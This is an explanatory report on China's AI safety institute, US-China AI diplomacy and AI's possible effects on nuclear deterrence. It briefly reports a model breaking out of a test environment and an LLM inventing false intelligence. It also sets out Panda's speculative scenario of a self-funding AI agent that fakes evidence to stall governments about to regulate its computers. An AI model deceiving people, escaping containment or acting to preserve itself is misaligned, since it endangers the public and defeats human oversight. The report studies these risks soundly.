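Most of these rules deal with what AI shows or tells people, and few address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon or escaping human control. In February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI summit, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) to address these risks. They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere.

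Scott Singer and two co-authors from outside Carnegie traced the history of China's AI safety institute through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) credits a small, well-connected group with founding it. One member, Andrew Yao, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computing, and had told a Shanghai conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Another, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, announced the institute. Several of the group had signed international statements on AI risk, and they wanted a place alongside the institutes that Britain and the United States announced at Bletchley in 2023.

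Other groups wanted the role too, and by late 2024 rival institutes existed in Beijing and Shanghai. Some websites already claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. The solution was a network that includes Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry, so the government did not have to choose a single institute.

CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. Its website was only in English, and its name differs by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, and its phone number and address were Tsinghua's. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA does not test models itself. Some of its members do, including testing whether models help people make dangerous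 chemicals, but the quality of their work is sometimes unclear.

The three were also unsure how CnAISDA relates to the government. Fu said it had official support, and they found the claim credible. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, a separate account from Stanford, also reported no clear indication that it was a government office.

Singer and colleagues proposed judging CnAISDA's influence by whether concrete commitments followed at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had already signed a domestic set of safety commitments. At the conference CnAISDA put its name to a slightly expanded version, but DeepSeek did not sign it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the 2024 international pledges in Seoul had fulfilled them, though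 compliance was patchy elsewhere too. More encouragingly, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own tests for frontier risks. On this evidence, CnAISDA has helped its members gain attention but has not yet made Chinese companies do much about safety.

### Did regulation hold China back?

American opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would let China take the lead in AI. President Trump gave that reason for postponing an executive order on AI, Dang and Quaggin reported in *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China*. The order he eventually signed only asks companies to submit powerful models for government vetting up to 30 days before release, according to Quaggin's *Trump’s AI order seeks security safeguards without slowing race with China*.

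Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, replied on 3 June that Chinese AI companies had taken off after Beijing regulated AI. The order of events is right, since China adopted its main rules between 2021 and 2023 and DeepSeek released R1 in 2025. That is a good answer to the view that any regulation must ruin an AI industry, and a voluntary vetting scheme is much milder than China's mandatory one.

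China's experience is a weaker guide to how much stricter safety rules would slow AI development. Singer and Sheehan themselves say that regulators eased off when they thought China was falling behind, so the companies grew quickly during a fairly permissive period. The rules also mostly made developers filter what their models say. A requirement to pause training when a model becomes dangerous would slow developers far more, and China has never tried one. In July, Sheehan said more cautiously that the rules "didn't dramatically slow down innovation". Nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would have moved without them.

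### What Chinese experts think of pacing

In a September essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. He also asked Washington to tighten its controls on chip exports to China and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones. China's foreign ministry called the essay fearmongering, The News International reported in *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War script".

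In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) thought that many people had read too much into the official attacks, which were mostly about how Amodei had described China and only briefly addressed whether AI should slow down. In the wider Chinese technology and policy world, they found more scepticism than rejection. Some people doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. In conversation, some influential policy experts said they were increasingly worried about risks from frontier AI and interested in pacing as one response.

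Their reading of the official statements is well supported. Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts in the *Global Times* article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* who saw both sides of the American debate as plans to contain China. Two days earlier, in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) had quoted experts who attacked the American attitude but also urged cooperation, arguing that no country can escape the risks by winning the race.

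The claim about private interest in pacing matters most for policy but has the weakest support. It rests on conversations with people Sheehan and Zhuang did not name, so nobody else can check how many there were or how influential they are. Chinese experts who talk to an American think tank are also likely to be among the most internationally minded. Carnegie's Chinese partners include Tsinghua, the university at the centre of CnAISDA. Sheehan and Zhuang did qualify the claim, writing that the wider community was "in no way embracing pacing".

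Thirteen days later, some prominent Chinese experts took a position much like the foreign ministry's. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that would hinder it. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relayed the remarks from the *South China Morning Post*. Tsinghua co-hosted the forum, according to Xie's (2026) state news agency report, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*. The speakers did favour safety measures and international cooperation, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026).

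Gao may say something different in private, and a state adviser has good reason not to contradict the foreign ministry on stage once it has taken a position. But a government that wanted to slow down would need people like him to argue for it publicly, and so far they are arguing against it.

### The case for distrust

Critics of engagement argue that Beijing talks about AI governance to gain standing abroad and loosen American restrictions, while its companies carry on as before. Carnegie has published some of the best evidence for this view. Singer and colleagues concluded that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. CnAISDA is a safety body with an English website and no laboratory, which is what one would expect if that were true.

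Sheehan's research suggests the opposite about the domestic rules. He called global leadership in AI governance a "nice-to-have" for Beijing, and observed that a country trying to impress foreigners would hardly have started by regulating recommendation algorithms, which few people abroad were discussing. These views can both be right, because China wrote its content rules for its own reasons and enforces them, while its work on catastrophic risk began largely in international meetings and has produced few binding requirements.

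Amodei's argument is about power, and would apply even if Beijing were sincere. He warned of "grave danger" to America and everyone else if China pulled ahead, and wrote that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. On this view, helping Chinese developers may strengthen a military rival. The worry is reasonable, since one of CnAISDA's members also works for the arms industry and Washington has put another on a trade blacklist. But the export controls Amodei wants as a condition for slowing down are also what Beijing most resents about the proposal.

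### Safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposed "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer because that serves its own security, whatever the other does, so the proposal does not require Washington to trust Beijing. He thought binding agreements were probably out of reach for now, but that the two sides could still tell each other about new threats and compare ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens or evading human control.

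Some of that knowledge could also help a rival build stronger models. Sheehan's rule of thumb is to share techniques that add far more safety than capability. If a method made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he would want even an adversary to use it. He also ruled out trading safety for chips, arguing that a government that takes up safety only as a concession will do it badly. If chips were all China wanted, he said, the Americans should walk away.

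Official talks would cover part of this, and Track 2 dialogues could handle less sensitive matters. Singer runs such dialogues for Carnegie. They are usually private, so outsiders can seldom tell what they achieve. Sheehan argues that they are useful because a long conversation shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. That seems true, but the other side could understand a risk and still not act on it. The Chinese experts who understand frontier risks best hold what Singer and colleagues called a minority position in China.

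The US and Chinese governments have moved slowly toward an official dialogue on AI. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the summit had produced one, but Washington at first issued no matching statement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that neither government had fully built the machinery to run such a dialogue. Shortly before Xi's return visit in September, Trump's team announced the dialogue and a hotline for AI emergencies.

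Jeffrey Prescott of Carnegie's American Statecraft Program harshly criticized the visit in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (2026). He complained that Trump had brought AI executives to the White House for a state dinner with Xi and negotiated nothing, in a week when OpenAI announced that it had paused training its most capable models after one broke out of a test environment. The hotline might amount to the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier calling each other. After the visit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China agreed.

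The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China, in its account, called for keeping AI under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The two governments have a channel and some shared language, but they have announced no limit on what their companies may build.

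This is close to what Sheehan thought possible, but neither government was necessarily following him. His influence is much harder to show than Singer's in California, where legislators named the report they were using. At least one colleague has taken up the idea: Prescott wrote that an understanding "even in parallel" could reduce the risk. American politicians do mention China's rules. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called them a "wake up call" in 2023, but Sheehan cited the remark as an example of people using the regulations to make a point without reading them.

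## Could AI undermine nuclear deterrence or start a nuclear war?

Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation. Countries have little reason to attack first if their rival has a second-strike capability, meaning it can absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back with nuclear weapons. AI could help one country destroy or block all of another's weapons, leaving it unable to retaliate. Even if both sides could still retaliate, AI could make a nuclear war by mistake more likely by giving leaders bad information or rushing them.

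Sam Winter-Levy, who studied the danger of a disarming attack, works in Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs Program. He and Nikita Lalwani, who had worked on technology policy at the White House, wrote *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. James Acton and Ankit Panda, who have written about war by mistake, are in the Nuclear Policy Program, as is Tong Zhao.

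### Finding the weapons

In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Winter-Levy and Lalwani explained why they think AI will probably not end deterrence. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons at once, disable the systems that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles fired in return.

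Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might detect faint traces of a submarine by combining sonar with satellite images of wakes and measurements of how steel hulls disturb the magnetic field. But watching whole oceans would take an enormous number of sensors and underwater drones, some of them in waters the enemy patrols. The enemy could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a country that attacked and missed one could still lose its cities.

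Winter-Levy acknowledged that submarines have been easier to find at times. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. But it could never track them well enough to destroy them all at once.

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks, which AI is better suited to finding. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training a model. An attacker would not need a truck's exact position, because it could narrow the search to a small area and bombard that area with nuclear warheads. But a defender can hide its trucks cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building decoys, driving faster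 and moving under cloud or at night. In a crisis, it could also attack the satellites.

An example with invented numbers shows roughly how good the attacker would have to be. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that none survives | Average number of survivors |
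|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | about 0.6% | 5 |
| 0.99 | about 37% | 1 |
| 0.999 | about 90% | 0.1 |

The chance of destroying all 100 launchers is the chance of destroying one, raised to the power of 100. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each one, and it would still have to deal with submarines and missile silos.

In a real attack the failures would probably be correlated, since one software flaw or one convincing type of decoy could save many launchers at once. In the extreme case, the attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers and a 5 per cent chance of missing every one. Each launcher still has a 0.95 chance of being hit and five still survive on average, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 per cent to 95 per cent. Correlation makes complete success more likely, but if the attack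 fails, the attacker faces retaliation from the whole force. The attacker would also struggle to estimate the risk, because nobody can rehearse the strike against the real targets.

Experts disagree about how much a few surviving weapons matter. Many academics think that a strike that destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the rest could still devastate the United States. American governments have long planned for "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Someone with that view would value a system that raised the success rate from 0.95 to 0.99, even though at least one weapon would probably still survive.

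### Blocking retaliation

An attacker could instead target nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. The American network has more than 150 parts, including satellites that detect the heat of missile launches, ground radars and airborne command posts. AI could help locate some of the mobile parts. It would not help much against command bunkers 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

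Winter-Levy thought hacking was the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker, and the hardest to assess. Even delaying the victim's response might give the attacker time to find more launchers. But hackers would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time, and a victim who noticed them might think a nuclear attack had begun. They also could not safely test their software on the real network. Some countries have also prepared to retaliate without their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire back if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically.

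Missile defence would have to work in under 30 minutes against perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound. AI could predict their paths and help tell warheads from decoys. But a rival can spoil the data AI relies on by disguising what its missiles do in tests, and decoys often cost much less than interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, the United States was discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but certainly not Russia's. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences could not stop.

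### Fear of losing deterrence

A country can become more dangerous without losing its second-strike capability. If it fears that AI could expose its nuclear weapons, it may build more of them, let lower-ranking officers order a launch, or cut radio traffic that an enemy could intercept. These steps make retaliation more certain but also make accidents more likely. Even driving launchers faster means more crashes involving nuclear missiles. Even if every side could still retaliate, the result could be a loss of strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis.

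The danger is greatest when AI improves faster than rivals can adapt. Rivals can see a country filling the ocean with sensors or building thousands of interceptors over several years. Better software for analysing intelligence is much harder to detect, so a rival might not know it had become vulnerable, or might wrongly believe it had. Winter-Levy and Lalwani urged governments to plan for very fast AI progress even if they think it unlikely, and to check their nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit. They also advised against talk of racing to build a wonder weapon.

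AI could also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI could work as a "fog of war machine" by making military deception more effective. That would help preserve deterrence.

### The case that a large AI lead could be enough

Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation argued in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that deterrence holds mostly because a disarming strike, though physically possible, has always cost too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence isn't worth building. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, it would be.

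Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leading country could then afford several huge projects at once:

- radar and laser satellites to find submarines and mobile launchers, with underwater drones to follow the submarines
- tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit
- missiles accurate enough to destroy silos with very small warheads, which might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions and so make leaders less reluctant to strike

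This is a serious reply to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, whose argument relies heavily on defenders having the time and money to respond. But the tenfold saving is doubtful. Pimpale used the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI eliminated both, total costs would fall by roughly half to two-thirds. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, which includes materials, welding and assembly, and Pimpale's forecast assumes no progress in robotics. He pointed out that some components are expensive mainly because of design and testing, so production costs could fall too, though probably not by enough. He did not discuss decoys, which are among the cheapest ways to hide a launcher.

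A smaller saving could still tempt a country that only wanted to limit the damage from retaliation. Pimpale also agreed with Winter-Levy and Lalwani that fear of such a system could do harm before anyone finished building it. Rivals might enlarge their arsenals and prepare to launch as soon as their sensors reported an attack, which would leave less time to catch a false alarm.

### War through entanglement

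Nuclear war could also begin without anyone planning a disarming strike. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (*International Security*, 2018), James Acton, who co-directs the Nuclear Policy Program, explained how a conventional war could turn nuclear through entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces or systems. Because the two kinds of forces share equipment, a conventional attack can look like, or become, a nuclear threat. Acton published the article years before today's AI models existed.

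American early-warning satellites and radars, for example, watch for nuclear attacks but also help defences shoot down conventional missiles, as Acton (2018) pointed out in another piece that year. In a conventional war, China might attack them just to get its conventional missiles through. Acton described three ways in which this could lead to nuclear war:

- **Crisis instability:** a country that fears losing its nuclear weapons may use them first.
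- **Misinterpreted warning:** Washington might take the attack on its satellites as preparation for a nuclear strike, although China had only conventional aims.
- **The damage-limitation window:** Washington might worry that, without its satellites, it would soon be unable to destroy Chinese nuclear weapons before China launched them, and escalate while it still could.

Acton later added a preface clarifying that he did not think the United States could take away China's or Russia's ability to retaliate. American leaders might try to limit the damage anyway, partly because they might not understand how badly the attempt would probably go. A false belief about military technology could therefore be enough to start a nuclear war, and an overconfident AI system could produce such a belief.

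AI probably worsens another danger Acton described. He warned that a country could discover hackers spying on its early-warning computers and mistakenly conclude that they meant to sabotage them. AI makes hacking cheaper and faster, so such intrusions are likely to become more common, and officials may have less time to work out what the intruder wants. Acton thought the only realistic first step was for each country to make its own war planners and weapons buyers take these risks into account.

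### AI in warning and command

Few people propose letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, so the practical question is how much it should shape what leaders see and the options they consider. More than 60 specialists discussed this at a meeting in Washington in February 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarised their views. They thought research and development might be among the less risky uses of AI, but that using it to advise leaders on decisions could be extremely dangerous. One panellist saw a benefit in slow decisions, because delay leaves time for diplomacy. The Pentagon, by contrast, wants to adopt AI quickly.

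Ankit Panda's background paper for the meeting is mostly about which lessons from the nuclear age apply to AI, and covers NC3 only briefly. The United States checks the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons, and Panda argued that this screening must expand as AI spreads into command systems, because using AI has changed some people's behaviour. He also noted that misperception, poor communication and badly run organisations caused some of the most dangerous nuclear crises. A well-designed AI model would not fix those problems, and militaries in a race may test their systems less thoroughly.

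AI could also make mistakes less likely. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, wrote that it could improve how warning systems process, check and present information. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI should be used throughout nuclear command, control and communications, though the decision to fire must stay with the president. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* recommended using language models to study how a crisis might escalate, but opposed reducing human involvement in launch decisions. These uses are reasonable if people have time to check the results, but they may not when missiles could arrive within half an hour.

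A recent incident shows how AI errors could lead to a military clash even when people make the decisions. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report. The report contained a false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article that relied on unnamed sources. Officials found the error shortly before the planned operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

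The incident described in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) is good evidence that false information from AI can pass through a military organisation and nearly cause a clash between nuclear powers. Biddle wrote that the incident could have led to human extinction, but that is a stretch, since several more things would have had to go wrong between boarding a ship and nuclear war.

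In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026), an essay in his personal newsletter, Panda imagines an AI agent that earns money to pay for its own computing power and keeps running without human help. It might pose online as an expert on one country's missiles and build a good record. Then, in a crisis, it could publish fake evidence that the country had moved its warheads, and a rival might put its own forces on higher alert. The agent's aim might be only to distract two governments that were about to regulate the computers it runs on, rather than to start a war. Panda thinks such agents are probably getting closer, but his scenarios are speculative, and he accepts that their plausibility depends on several assumptions.

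It is hard to know how far AI has entered nuclear systems. Two specialists, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work on protecting NC3 from hackers continued. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026) found that AI improves China's military command and surveillance, but it relied partly on technical journals, media and industry reports because official policies are unclear.

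Tong Zhao studies China's nuclear forces and would be an obvious person to explain the Chinese side. A photograph in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) shows him on a July 2026 panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems, but there is little public record of his views on AI.

The Nuclear Policy Program seems to have published little that is mainly about AI. Panda's background paper appeared in another institute's report. He discussed AI and nuclear command with Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology in a September 2026 podcast, *AI, Nuclear Command and Control, and Competitive Dynamics*, which War on the Rocks also published (Reiner and Panda, 2026).

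### What Washington and Beijing have said

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and made a non-binding agreement that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Retired general John Shanahan welcomed the agreement in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. But he thought it drew attention away from a harder problem, which is that AI in many parts of the system could make leaders too confident in the information they receive, even if a human gives the final order.

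Presidents Trump and Xi apparently went further in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, described the agreement as covering major military actions and noted that neither government had explained how it would work.

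The Shenzhen understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons, but it may require less. A person who approves whatever a computer recommends is "involved" in the decision without really controlling it. People were involved throughout the Chinese ship incident. A useful agreement would have to specify what the person must be able to check and how long they must have to check it.

Such an agreement may be easier to reach than most arms control agreements. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in November 2026 that militaries adopt AI slowly enough that an agreement made now would remain useful for years. It also noted that governments have made no formal commitment to keep AI out of launch decisions. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

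There is no public sign that Carnegie's nuclear scholars influenced either understanding. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Don Bacon spoke at the Washington meeting for which Panda wrote his paper, but that does not show that either man used the paper. According to McGuire, the American idea of restricting AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons came from a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt led.
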